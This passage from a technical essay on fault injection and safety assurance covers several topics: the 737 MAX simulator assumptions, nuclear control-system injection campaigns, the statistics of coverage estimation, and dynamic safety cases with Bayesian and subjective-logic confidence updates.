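*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2019) reports that in those tests Boeing moved the simulated stabiliser at the same rate and for the same length of time as MCAS would have. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning, feel the control column getting heavier and notice the nose dropping.

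The tests did not include the faulty sensor or the alerts it caused. A falsely high angle reading also sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and can bring up warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. Boeing told the Safety Board that it had wanted to evaluate how pilots responded to unwanted MCAS activation, whatever the cause. The simulator pilots therefore had one problem to recognise, while the accident crews had several seemingly unrelated ones at once. The Safety Board concluded that the accident crews had not responded as Boeing had assumed.

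In its 2019 report on the first accident, Indonesia's transport safety committee also found that the simulator tests for the hazard assessment never let MCAS move the stabiliser by the full 2.5 degrees that the final design allowed. Boeing had raised the limit from 0.6 degrees during flight testing, so the original assessment was out of date before the aircraft entered service.

One simulator result did contradict the assumption. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) reports that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and described the outcome as catastrophic. Even an incomplete test can reveal a problem that someone then has to act on.

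The aircraft also had a monitor that should have alerted pilots when the two angle sensors disagreed, but because of a software mistake it worked only on aircraft with an optional display. Boeing discovered this in 2017, after deliveries had begun. Injecting different readings into the two sensor inputs on an aircraft without that display would have shown that no alert appeared.

### Injecting an effect or its cause

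Testers can reasonably inject a fault's effect instead of its cause when nothing else about the cause could change the response. For example, they can suppress lidar messages to stand in for a cracked solder joint. Boeing similarly tested an effect, stabiliser movement, but the test reproduced only one of the several ways the sensor fault reached the crew, even though it seemed to cover every possible reason for the movement.

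Engineers could easily make the same mistake with the truck. Suppose its front lidar and front radar share a power supply. Engineers suppress the lidar messages, and the truck uses its radar to stop in time. This is good evidence that the truck can handle a failed lidar, but they haven't tested a failure of the power supply, which would disable both sensors.

If they cut the power instead, both sensors stop working, along with anything else on that supply that the drawings don't show. The engineers don't have to know all the consequences in advance. Cutting the power requires real hardware, or a simulation that includes the shared supply, and each test covers only one cause. A practical compromise is to inject effects in most runs and inject the cause wherever the analysis shows that it affects more than one part of the system.

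A design review of the 737 MAX could have supplied that analysis. In a failure modes and effects analysis, the row for "angle sensor reads too high" should have listed the stick shaker and the alerts along with MCAS. According to the Indonesian committee, Boeing did not have to examine unwanted MCAS activation with a failure modes analysis or a fault tree because the hazard was rated "major". The Safety Board found that the stabiliser safety assessment it examined left out the additional alerts. The simulator tests that were supposed to check the assessment left them out too.

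### The cost of testing the real system

The Virginia researchers had no source code for System I's system software and could not use its test ports, because the details were proprietary, so they could not use several injection methods. A team reviewing documents would mostly avoid these difficulties. The NRC study advises outside assessors to set aside 25 per cent of a project's effort for working with the vendor. A vendor testing its own product already has the knowledge but is less independent.

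For System I the team used an in-circuit emulator, a device that controls the processor from outside. It could delay the processor by tens of milliseconds, a large part of a 50-millisecond control cycle. In one set of experiments, these delays often triggered the watchdog timer, which reacts when a processor stops responding, and spoiled the run. For System II the team built its own injector, which was much faster.

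The runs were slow. A campaign of 200 memory faults on System II took about 17 hours. The function-block and operating-system experiments took about five months of work, spread over a longer period. The project produced around 10 gigabytes of data, and the researchers had to write separate programs to analyse each system's output. They admit that they had run several thousand experiments before they appreciated how much the statistical model should have shaped the design.

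Fault injection confirmed much of what the vendor had said about System I and sometimes gave information that the NRC study calls "very difficult to deduce from vendor information alone". The study presents injection as a complement to existing reviews, not a replacement. This seems right, especially because the team needed design information to decide where to inject faults and to interpret the silent runs.

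### What a clean result proves

Ladkin (2014) objects that "no problems found" proves little without a separate argument that the campaign was complete. A single failed run can refute a claim, but a successful run supports it only for the fault and conditions tested. Someone has to justify extending the result to other faults or conditions.

The nuclear results show how much justification this can take. On System II, the team injected faults into all 80 function blocks of the protection application but only 22 of about 100 operating-system functions, and used a single accident scenario. The measured coverage of the application was 100 per cent, which the NRC study cautiously uses statistical methods to reduce to about 99.95 per cent. Those methods can allow for the limited number of runs, but not for types of fault that the team never sampled.

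The team's own reliability model, an analysis on paper, points to an important omission in the testing. When the researchers varied the coverage of the main processors from 90 to 100 per cent, the probability of system failure hardly changed, because the output module has another chance to catch an error. When they varied the output module's coverage, the probability changed by a factor of more than 100. Yet they had injected faults into the main processors and took the output module's figure from their operating-system experiments. The next campaign should therefore start with the output module.

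Stachour (2014) defends fault injection as a remedy for confirmation bias, which Leveson criticises in safety cases. Injection tests are worth running because they make engineers watch their design deal with a fault. This benefit does not answer Ladkin's objection, because the same bias can affect the choice of faults. The NRC study observes that selection almost always begins with the faults the designers intended the system to handle, and warns that the system may be vulnerable to others.

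The researchers suggest combining the design assumptions with failure records, laboratory tests of components and the conditions in which the system will operate. Failure records alone are a poor guide because they often describe how a system failed without giving the cause, and they go out of date. Chips from the 1990s, for example, had larger transistors that cosmic particles rarely disturbed, while newer chips are more vulnerable. The researchers also want a written record of why the team chose each type of fault, so that a licensing reviewer can challenge the choice. Such a record would supply much of the argument that Ladkin asks for, though it could never prove that the list of faults is complete. Having people who did not design the system choose the faults would help reduce the bias.

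### Whether safety cases work

Better evidence improves a safety case, but whether safety cases make systems safer is a separate question. Habli and colleagues (2020) question whether anyone has shown that they do. This is hard to test by experiment because serious accidents are rare, and an industry that adopts safety cases usually changes its rules, training and equipment too, so a later fall in accidents could have several explanations. Haddon-Cave's conclusion about the Nimrod's safety case is an informed judgement about one accident, not a comparison between aircraft with and without safety cases.

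The doubt affects fault injection less than it might seem to. If engineers inject a lidar loss and the truck brakes two seconds late, they have found a defect worth repairing, even if they never write a safety case. A clean result depends much more on the safety case, because only its argument connects a few thousand successful runs to the claim that the truck is safe.

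## How many injected faults does a safety claim need?

Whether a few thousand successful runs are enough depends on how often the claim allows the system to fail. Safety targets are usually rates, such as one dangerous failure in a billion hours. An injection campaign measures the proportion of injected faults that the safety mechanisms handled. Engineers need to know how often faults occur before they can turn that proportion into a rate.

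### From coverage to a failure rate

Coverage is a conditional probability, written

c = P(the system handles the fault | a fault has occurred)

where the vertical bar means "given that". If faults occur at a rate of λ per hour and the safety mechanisms miss a fraction 1 − c of them, then

rate of unhandled faults = λ × (1 − c)

Suppose the truck develops a relevant fault once in 10,000 hours, so λ = 10⁻⁴ per hour. With a coverage of 0.999, the mechanisms miss one fault in a thousand, and unhandled faults occur at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. If the target is 10⁻⁹ per hour and the fault rate stays the same, the mechanisms can miss only one fault in 100,000, which requires a coverage of 0.99999.

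This formula leaves out the possibility that a redundant system handles every fault correctly and then runs out of spare parts. Arlat and colleagues argue that this is usually orders of magnitude less likely than mishandling the first fault, especially on missions much shorter than the time between faults. They also treat coverage as a function of time, since the share of faults handled grows with the time allowed for a response. For the truck, a fault counts as handled only if the response comes within the 1.8-second limit.

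Small differences in coverage greatly affect predicted reliability. In the final version of the Delta-4 network, 4,019 injected faults caused an error and the system failed to tolerate 18 of them, for a coverage of 99.55 per cent. Arlat and colleagues assumed that a tenth of each computer's failures start in its network controller, where they had injected the faults, and that voting between the computers handles all the others. On the pessimistic assumption that any untolerated fault brings down all four computers, the network fails at about 4 × 0.1 × 0.0045 = 0.0018 times the rate of a single computer. It should therefore run roughly 550 times as long before failing, which is close to the 500 they report. Their 95 per cent confidence limits for coverage were 99.34 and 99.70 per cent, and between those limits the predicted improvement rises from a factor of 400 to 800.

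### The zero-failure rule

The simplest way to support a coverage claim is to inject many randomly chosen faults and see the system handle all of them. If the true coverage is c, the system handles one fault with probability c, two in a row with probability c², and n in a row with probability cⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, engineers choose n large enough that a system with coverage c or worse would have at most a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score:

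cⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(c)

The inequality changes direction because ln(c) is negative. When c is close to 1, ln(c) is almost exactly −(1 − c), and ln(0.05) is almost −3, so n is about 3/(1 − c). Claiming a tenfold smaller proportion of unhandled faults therefore requires ten times as many runs. The table gives the time for five-minute runs on one test bench, as in the Delta-4 campaign.

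| Coverage to show | Runs needed with no failure | Runs needed with one failure | Time with no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 299 | 473 | 25 hours |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | about 4,740 | 10 days |
| 0.9999 | 29,956 | about 47,400 | 104 days |
| 0.99999 | about 300,000 | about 474,000 | nearly 3 years |

A confidence of 95 per cent means that a system that falls short of the claim would pass such a test at most one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that the claim has a 95 per cent chance of being true. Calculating the probability that the claim is true requires a Bayesian analysis, which also needs a starting belief about the system.

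More test benches or faster simulations shorten the calendar time. Engineers can also reduce the number of runs by working out which faults must have the same effect. Wang, Trivedi and colleagues study one such approach in *The impact of fault expansion on the interval estimate for fault detection coverage*. For example, if a program stores a value and next reads it 1,000 cycles later, flipping a given bit of that value has the same effect in any of those cycles. One run then gives the outcome for 1,000 possible faults, and the analyst must count it as 1,000 in the total.

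### One failure

Suppose the truck fails one of its 2,995 runs. The measured coverage is still 2,994/2,995, or better than 0.9996, but the campaign no longer supports 0.999 with 95 per cent confidence. A system with a coverage of exactly 0.999 would have no failures or one failure with probability

cⁿ + n(1 − c)cⁿ⁻¹

which falls to 5 per cent only after about 4,740 runs. Allowing two failures raises the number to about 6,300.

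Before they start, the engineers should decide how many failures to allow. If they plan 2,995 runs and extend the campaign to 4,740 only when one run fails, a poor system gets two chances to pass. A system with a coverage of exactly 0.999 would then pass about 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5.

Engineers should repair the defect that caused the failure. But the repaired truck is a different system, so the strict approach is to start counting again from zero. To keep the earlier successes, engineers must argue that the repair couldn't have affected them.

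### Conditions for using the rule

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If engineers inject the same frozen lidar at the same moment on the same simulated road 3,000 times, a deterministic simulator produces the same result every time, so they have in effect done one run. If they pick 50 chips and inject 60 faults into each, they get less information than they would from 3,000 separately chosen faults, because faults in the same chip tend to have similar outcomes. *Using multi-stage and stratified sampling for inferring fault-coverage probabilities* (Constantinescu, 1995) develops estimates for sampling in stages like this. Runs can also affect one another if an error survives from one to the next, so the Delta-4 test equipment reset the network and recovered crashed computers automatically.

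The sample also has to be representative of real use. Arlat and colleagues recommend drawing both the faults and the activations at random from the distributions expected in operation. Because the workload must be representative too, the Virginia team in the NRC study generated its sensor readings with a reactor simulation code.

The claim also depends on judging each run correctly. If the software that checks the truck's runs misses half of the failures, 2,995 runs with no reported failures support a coverage of only 0.998. Running more tests doesn't reveal this error, so engineers should test the checking software on runs they know to be failures.

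Finally, the system has to stay the same throughout the campaign and afterwards. An early version of the Delta-4 network controller and its software had a coverage of 85.02 per cent. A later software release raised this to 90.32 per cent, and the version with 99.55 per cent also had new self-checking hardware. Combining the runs from all three would give a coverage figure that doesn't apply to any of them.

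An improvement can invalidate an old result. *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) analyses systems in which a checker monitors the output of a main program. A programmer might remove a bug whose effects the checker always caught and accidentally introduce a rarer one that the checker misses. The complete system may then fail more often even though the main program fails less often.

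### Easy faults and hard faults

Campaigns often contain too many faults that are easy to inject, and these may also be easy for the system to handle. Suppose the engineers inject 10,000 lidar faults. In 9,000 runs the lidar goes silent, and the truck mishandles 9 of these faults. In the other 1,000 the lidar freezes but keeps sending new timestamps, and the truck mishandles 50. Pooling the results gives 59 mishandled faults in 10,000, or a coverage of 0.9941.

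Now suppose repair records show that 30 per cent of real lidar faults are freezes, although they made up only 10 per cent of the campaign. The share of real faults that the truck would mishandle is

0.7 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.0157

so coverage is 0.9843. The fleet of a thousand trucks that loses 150 lidars a year should expect about 2.4 unhandled losses a year, while the pooled figure predicts 0.9.

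This correction is stratified sampling. Engineers divide the faults into classes, called strata, estimate the coverage of each class separately, and weight each estimate by the share of real faults that belong to that class. They don't have to inject the classes in their real proportions. They can in fact get a more precise answer by running more tests on the class that contributes most to the uncertainty. If a class has weight w, coverage c and n runs, it adds

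w² × c(1 − c)/n

to the variance of the overall estimate. In the example, nearly all of the variance comes from the freezes. With 9,000 silent faults and 1,000 freezes, the overall coverage has a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points. With 2,500 silent faults and 7,500 freezes, the margin shrinks to about 0.17 points for the same total number of runs.

These margins rely on a normal approximation, which treats the possible error as a symmetric bell curve. It works badly when failures are rare. After 2,995 runs without a failure, it gives a coverage of 1 with a margin of zero, as if the engineers had proved the system perfect. In *On stratified sampling for high coverage estimations*, Powell, Cukier and Arlat (1996) developed confidence limits that avoid this approximation in stratified campaigns. They compared three methods. Only one was practical to compute, and it was often more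 conservative, supporting a lower coverage than the other two from the same data.

Stratification can weaken the coverage claim that a given number of runs supports. Suppose engineers divide 3,000 runs equally among ten fault classes and see no failures. Each class has 300 runs, enough to support a coverage of 0.99. An analyst who combines the ten limits can claim no more than 0.99 overall, although 3,000 successes in a single random sample would support 0.999. Cukier, Powell and Arlat (1999), in *Coverage estimation methods for stratified fault-injection*, added Bayesian methods to the comparison. In a related analysis of two hypothetical systems, *Frequentist and Bayesian Coverage Estimations for Stratified Fault-Injection* reports that one Bayesian method was valid for both and much less conservative than the earlier methods, though still conservative compared with simple random sampling.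 Simple sampling therefore seems the better choice when engineers can draw faults in their real proportions, but they usually can't, and stratification is meant for those cases.

Engineers often divide a campaign by operating condition and combine the results in a weighted average. Popov and Strigini show that weighting each condition by how often the system meets it is generally incorrect, because coverage is conditional on something having gone wrong. Suppose the truck spends 90 per cent of its time on motorways, where its coverage is 0.999, and 10 per cent on city streets, where it is 0.98. Weighting by driving time gives 0.9971. But if half of all lidar losses happen in the city because of potholes, the correct weights are equal and coverage is 0.9895. The truck then mishandles more than three times as many faults as the first calculation predicts. In other cases the mistake understates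 coverage, so engineers can't treat the incorrect figure as an upper or lower bound.

### Searching for the worst faults

Random sampling is a slow way to find defects. If the truck mishandles one fault in 10,000, engineers have to inject 10,000 random faults on average to see one failure. A search can be much faster because it uses earlier results, or a model of the system, to choose the faults most likely to cause harm. DriveFI, a fault-injection tool for self-driving software, searches this way.

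Suppose a search finds 30 failures in 500 runs on this truck. The failures give engineers useful examples to investigate, but dividing 470 by 500 would give a coverage of 0.94 when the true figure is 0.9999. Because the search targets failures, the proportion of its runs that fail is a poor estimate of the proportion of real faults that cause failures. It is equally hard to estimate coverage from a search that finds no failures. The system may be very good, or the search may have missed the faults that cause failures, and engineers can't use the zero-failure rule to determine which.

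Arlat and colleagues call the search for defects "fault removal" and the estimation of coverage "fault forecasting". One campaign can serve both purposes if the engineers know the probability that the search would select each fault. They then weight each fault's result by its probability in real use divided by its probability of selection, a technique called importance sampling.

For example, suppose analysis identifies a group of dangerous-looking faults that make up 1 per cent of real faults. The engineers take half of their 1,000 runs from this group, so each result from it has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. If 25 of these 500 runs fail and none of the other 500 do, the estimated share of unhandled faults is 25 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.0005, and the estimated coverage is 0.9995. However, the other faults make up 99 per cent of real faults, and 500 successes support a coverage of only about 0.994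 for them, so the campaign doesn't yet justify much confidence in the overall estimate.

Weighting cannot correct for faults that a search had no chance of choosing, because there are no results to weight. A practical plan is to search first, fix the weaknesses the search finds, freeze the design, and then test a new random sample of faults to support the coverage claim. The search runs shouldn't count towards that sample.

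### Testing for ultra-high reliability

Instead of injecting faults, engineers can operate the system normally and wait for failures. A similar zero-failure rule then applies to hours rather than runs. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers need about three billion hours without a failure. A thousand trucks, each driving 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to accumulate that many.

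In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli, then at NASA, argued that testing takes too long to measure the very low failure rates required of aircraft and other critical systems. Their example is a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission, which corresponds to an average of 10¹⁰ hours between failures. A single copy on test would take about 1.14 million years on average to fail, and with 10,000 copies the first failure would still take an average of 114 years. They add that fault-tolerant systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten copies, and that a single failure gives a very uncertain estimate anyway.

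Butler and Finelli also tested reliability growth models as a possible shortcut. These models use the improvement seen while programmers remove bugs to predict how reliable a program will eventually become. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.00077 as programmers removed the first few bugs. Butler and Finelli extended this trend to the reliability needed by a flight control system that processes ten inputs a second. By their calculation, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years because the later bugs so rarely show up in testing.

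Faster testing helps only when a system is idle between inputs. If a system receives one input a day and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that testing would take 1.3 years, which is feasible. A flight controller already receives ten inputs a second, so it has no idle time to remove, and neither does the truck's controller.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, where they considered testing, experience with similar products, models of redundant components, and mathematical proof. Each can add confidence, but they concluded that even together these fell far short of what some applications required. Redundant programs, for instance, tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so their failures are not independent.

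*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, a paper from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, reports that the general functional safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for its most demanding safety level, though the standard also notes that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to show this way.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back at their paper in *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* and say that cheap computing has since made very long tests feasible through simulation. Doubts about the test equipment and the correctness of its verdicts then become the main limit on what anyone can claim. They also object to readers who credit them with a fixed limit, such as a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand, because they think the limit depends on the system and on the evidence its developers can collect. This seems right,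 and it makes the details of an injection campaign more important than any general rule about what testing can achieve.

### How far fault injection avoids these limits

With fault injection, engineers don't have to wait for faults to occur. If a fault occurs every 10,000 hours on average and the target is 10⁻⁹ unhandled faults an hour, they need about 300,000 injections. At five minutes each, these take 25,000 hours of testing, compared with three billion hours without injection. This shortens testing by a factor of 120,000, the average time between faults divided by the length of a run.

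To use this result, the engineers still have to show that the fault rate is 10⁻⁴ per hour or less. About 30,000 hours without a fault would support this with 95 per cent confidence, and the fleet of a thousand trucks drives that many hours in under four days. The rate is harder to show for a new sensor with no history. If the fault rate and the coverage each have 95 per cent confidence, the simplest safe statement about their product has only 90 per cent confidence.

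The formula λ × (1 − c) also covers only the faults in the fault model. A software mistake might make the truck misread an unusual road layout even when all its hardware is working. If such mistakes cause a dangerous failure once in a hundred million hours, the truck misses its target of 10⁻⁹ per hour by a factor of ten, even with perfect coverage of lidar faults. Butler and Finelli's argument still applies in full to these failures.

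Injecting artificial software bugs doesn't solve this problem. Popov and Strigini contrast it with testing how a computer responds to cosmic radiation. Engineers can put the computer in a beam that is stronger than natural radiation but has the same mix of particles and the same spread across the chips. Faults then arrive more often, but there is little reason to expect a change in coverage, the share of faults the computer handles, provided it finishes dealing with one fault before the next arrives. A coverage estimate from the beam should therefore be accurate for normal use.

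The real bugs in software are the unknown ones that its developers left behind. Injected bugs may be nothing like them, so a checker could catch every injected bug and still miss every real one. Popov and Strigini point out that coverage can in principle take any value from 0 to 1 when the faults or the workload change. They consider such extremes unlikely, but object that published coverage estimates seldom include an argument about how large the error might be. They also see no reason to assume that the product that copes best with injected bugs will cope best with its own. They accept that injection is useful for debugging, and that failing to tolerate a standard set of bugs may reveal poor development. Their criticism seems to rule out using injected bugs to support a figure such as 0.99999.

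A weaker form of the same problem affects hardware faults. Suppose nobody thought to inject the kinds of fault that make up 1 per cent of real lidar faults. If the engineers have no evidence of how the truck handles those faults, they can't claim a coverage above 0.99, however many injections they run. To support a coverage of 0.99999, they would have to show that fewer than one real fault in 100,000 falls outside the fault model.

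Repair records can help with this, but the zero-failure rule applies to them too. If 299 real lidar faults in a row match the fault model, they support the claim that fewer than 1 per cent fall outside it. The fleet would take about two years to supply that many. Supporting a claim of fewer than one in 100,000 would require 300,000 real faults, which would take the fleet 2,000 years.

The rest of the support has to come from the design. A monitor that counts lidar messages detects missing messages whatever the cause, so engineers can reasonably argue that it will also detect them when the cause is one nobody has seen yet. That argument doesn't cover a lidar that keeps sending messages with slightly wrong distances.

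## How does a test result change the safety case?

A test result changes a safety case by supporting or contradicting one of its claims, and the effect depends on how engineers worded that claim. If they claim that the truck always detects the loss of its front lidar within one second, a single detection after two seconds refutes the claim. One failure may not refute a claim that the truck handles at least 999 faults in 1,000, but engineers then need more runs to support it. Either way, someone has to identify the claim the result concerns, work out what else depends on it, and decide what to do.

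Traditional practice makes little provision for changing a safety case after approval. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) describes the usual attitude that if an argument needs changing once the system is in operation, it was invalid to begin with.

### Dynamic safety cases

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposed a different approach, the dynamic safety case, in which engineers link the claims to measurements and reassess them throughout the system's life. In *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, a presentation based on that paper, Habli points out that everything a safety argument normally relies on can change, including the design, the environment, the list of hazards and the estimates of risk. He illustrates the gap between documentation and practice with pages from a Boeing 757 handbook, shown once as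 printed and once with the pilots' notes.

The method is a cycle of four activities. Engineers identify the main uncertainties in the argument and choose a measurable quantity that corresponds to each. They monitor those quantities, analyse the data to update their confidence in the claims, and respond by changing the system, its environment or the argument.

Some responses to a test result are rules written in advance. Habli gives two examples. If traffic turns out to be denser than the argument assumed, a software tool removes the branches of the argument that depend on that assumption. If confidence in a claim falls below a set level, the tool creates an urgent task for an engineer to inspect the evidence. Removing a branch makes the document more accurate but doesn't make the system safer, so the first rule needs a further response.

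### Safety performance indicators

Engineers connect measurements to claims with safety performance indicators (SPIs). An SPI sets a threshold for a measured quantity, and violating that threshold counts as evidence against a specific claim. The term has long been used in aviation, and UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, applies it to self-driving vehicles.

Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, build an indicator in stages. They start with directly observable measures, such as the times at which the truck's lidar stopped and the alarm sounded. From these they compute a metric, such as the number of alarms that came more than a second late. The indicator adds a threshold and an exposure, for example "at most one late alarm in 1,000 lidar losses". The exposure is needed to judge whether one late alarm is a bad result.

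An SPI can be lagging, such as the number of crashes, or leading, such as the number of late alarms. A leading SPI can warn engineers before anyone is hurt. Fault injection is a good source of data for leading SPIs.

A violated SPI also affects the claims further up the argument. Denney and colleagues colour each claim green, orange or red according to the latest data. Under their strict rule, one red sub-claim turns the parent claim red. Under a more permissive rule, the parent turns red only if none of its other sub-claims is green. The claim that the truck stops safely needs the strict rule, because good brakes can't make up for an alarm that comes too late. The permissive rule makes more sense where the sub-claims are alternatives, such as two independent ways of detecting the same fault.

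### The taxiing example

Denney and Pai show how the numbers change with the example of an aircraft that steers itself along a runway. A neural network, a program trained on examples, estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it is heading. A conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. The hazard is that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline and could then run off the side of the runway.

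In the scenario, an aircraft moves along a wet runway at 25 knots at dusk, with poor visibility and no crosswind. A bow tie diagram shows the causes on the left, the hazard in the middle and the consequences on the right. Between them are barriers, the safety mechanisms that should break the chain. The causes include a controller malfunction and centreline markings that the camera can't see. Four barriers should keep the aircraft near the centreline, and a fifth, emergency braking, should stop it if it strays.

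The example calculation concerns a barrier called perception failover, which disengages the neural network when the aircraft deviates too far. The barrier worked in 24 of 32 flight tests during development. Denney and Pai use these results to set the prior, which represents what is known before the new data. The prior is a beta distribution, Beta(24, 8), which gives a relative likelihood to every possible value of the barrier's true success probability p and has a mean of 24/32 = 0.75.

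After the system enters service, the operators want aircraft to clear the runway faster, so they let the aircraft deviate further before the failover acts. In the next ten taxi operations under these conditions, the barrier fails four times by its original requirement. To update the prior, Denney and Pai multiply it by the probability of the new data for each value of p. Leaving out constants, this gives

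p²³(1 − p)⁷ × p⁶(1 − p)⁴ = p²⁹(1 − p)¹¹

which is Beta(30, 12). The update therefore amounts to adding six successes and four failures to the earlier counts. The new mean is 30/42, or 0.714.

The ten demands on the barrier are operational, meaning they arose during taxiing and nobody injected them. All the figures are illustrative. Under these conditions, the sample safety target that Denney and Pai give elsewhere in the paper works out at one overrun in 100,000 operations, which the system would miss even before the change.

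The SPI for this barrier allows at most two failures in ten operations, so four failures violate it. But a barrier that really works 75 per cent of the time has about a 47 per cent chance of failing at least three times in ten operations, and about a 22 per cent chance of failing at least four times. For such a barrier, the SPI would raise a false alarm in almost half of all ten-operation runs, because the threshold is so tight and the exposure so short. The small drop in the mean, from 0.75 to 0.714, better reflects what ten operations can show.

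### From the barrier to the overrun

The risk of an overrun also depends on how often the markings are hidden. The prior for this probability is Beta(10, 190), with a mean of 0.05. Denney and Pai reason that four barrier failures require the markings to have been hidden at least four times, so they update the distribution to Beta(14, 196), with a mean of 0.067. With both new values in their risk model, the estimated probability of an overrun rises from 1.60 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.39 × 10⁻⁵ per operation. The risk ratio, the new estimate divided by the approved one, is 1.49.

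A rough calculation suggests that most of the increase comes from the hidden markings. The probability that the markings are hidden and the failover then fails rose from 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125 to 0.067 × 0.286 = 0.019, a factor of 1.52. The higher probability of hidden markings contributes a factor of 1.33, and the weaker barrier contributes 1.14. The overall ratio is slightly lower than 1.52, presumably because controller malfunctions can also cause an overrun and their probability hasn't changed.

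However, the example is slightly inconsistent. Denney and Pai count the six operations without a failure as successes of the barrier, which implies that the barrier had to act in all ten. Yet they count hidden markings in only four. If the markings were hidden in all ten operations, the factor of 1.52 becomes about 2.2. If they were hidden in only four, the barrier failed every time it was needed, and the factor is about 1.8. An operator using this method therefore has to record every demand on a barrier as well as every failure.

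### Practical drift

Denney and Pai designed the method to detect practical drift, in which a system's operating risk gradually rises above the approved level while the system still appears safe. Drift often begins with a reasonable compromise between safety and performance. For example, the operators delay the failover, runway traffic improves and no aircraft leaves the runway, so they feel free to relax another safety measure.

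In the example, the overrun risk stays in the "low" category after the first change, and only the risk ratio shows an increase. The operators then allow the aircraft to stray further before emergency braking begins. This raises the estimated probability of an overrun to about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, 15 times the approved level and above the target. Even at this rate, an overrun would occur only about once in 4,200 operations, so the operators could go a long time without seeing one.

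Denney and Pai insist that the definition of a failure must stay the same when the operators relax a barrier. Otherwise, some or all of the four failures might disappear from the records because they would meet the looser requirement. They also suggest plotting the risk ratio over time and treating a steady rise as a sign of drift. A ratio is easier to defend than an absolute probability as small as 10⁻⁵, though it still depends on the same risk model. Their prototype passes only the means through that model, so it doesn't yet show how uncertain the final figure is.

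### Adding injected demands

Ten operational demands are very few, and engineers could get many more by injecting faults. The following extension of the taxiing example uses invented figures and does not come from Denney and Pai. Suppose engineers take the barrier as originally approved and hide the centreline markings in the camera images 100 times, under the conditions in the scenario, and the barrier works 97 times. The original prior, Beta(24, 8), then becomes Beta(24 + 97, 8 + 3) = Beta(121, 11), with a mean of 121/132, or about 0.917.

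The engineers hid the markings on purpose, so these results are evidence about the barrier but not about how often the markings are hidden in operation. The distribution for hidden markings must therefore stay at Beta(10, 190). The probability that the markings are hidden and the barrier fails is then 0.05 × 0.083 = 0.0042, a third of the original figure. If a database automatically added the 100 injections to the count of hidden markings, the distribution would become Beta(110, 190), with a mean of 0.37. The probability of hidden markings and a barrier failure would then appear to be 0.031, more than twice the original figure, even though the tests had gone well. Records of injected and real demands therefore need separate labels from the start.

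The prior also needs checking, because it contains eight failures from flight tests and the engineers may have repaired the defects behind some or all of them. If so, those failures came from a version of the barrier that no longer exists. Deleting them gives Beta(121, 3) and a mean of 0.976, but keeps the old version's 24 successes without its failures. If the engineers can't justify keeping those successes, they could discard all 32 flight tests and start from Beta(1, 1), which treats every success probability as equally likely. With the 100 injections, this gives Beta(98, 4) and a mean of 0.961. The choice between 0.917, 0.961 and 0.976 depends on an engineering judgement about the repair, so the reasons for it belong in the safety case. The engineers will face the same judgement again if they repair whatever caused the three new failures.

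Combining injected and operational demands can also hide a conflict between their results. Suppose this barrier, after working in 97 of 100 injections, fails in four of its next ten operational demands. Adding everything together gives Beta(127, 15), whose mean of 0.894 looks like a modest setback. But if the barrier really worked 97 per cent of the time, the probability of four or more failures in ten would be about one in 7,000. It is much more likely that the injected demands were easier than the real ones, or that someone has changed the barrier. Engineers should compare the two sets of results before combining them, because a disagreement like this is more informative than the average.

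If the injections resemble real demands only loosely, an analyst can count each one as a fraction of a trial. If each counts as one-tenth of a trial, the 100 injections give Beta(33.7, 8.3), with a mean of 0.80. The analyst needs to justify the fraction, which is hard to do without some real demands for comparison.

### Penalising violations at once

With Bayesian updating, a long record of success reduces the effect of new failures. This is correct if nothing has changed, but it makes the method slow to react to a change. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, 2026) therefore proposes a rule that raises confidence slowly and cuts it immediately after a violation.

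Subjective logic, the mathematics behind the rule, represents an opinion about a claim by three numbers that add up to 1. After r successes and s failures, they are

belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

so uncertainty shrinks as evidence of either sort accumulates. Each opinion also corresponds to a beta distribution. The main difference from Denney and Pai's method comes when new evidence arrives.

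Herd and Heinemann's example is a neural network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In design-time tests, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. They then increased the uncertainty by hand because they couldn't be sure of the test data's quality. In simulated driving, a monitor checked every camera frame and recorded a violation if the network missed at least half of the cones within a set distance. The monitor turned each group of ten frames into a new opinion about the SPI.

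The update has two steps. One adds the evidence from the ten frames to the opinion about the claim, much as in Bayesian updating. The other transfers some of the belief in the claim to disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief in the SPI. If three of the ten frames contain violations, the disbelief in the SPI is 3/12 = 0.25. If the rule transfers exactly that share, a belief of 0.90 in the claim drops to about 0.68 after one second or less of driving. A Bayesian who treated the ten frames like ten more cones would lower the estimate only from 0.956 to 0.955. If no frames contain violations, the disbelief in the SPI is zero and the second step transfers nothing.

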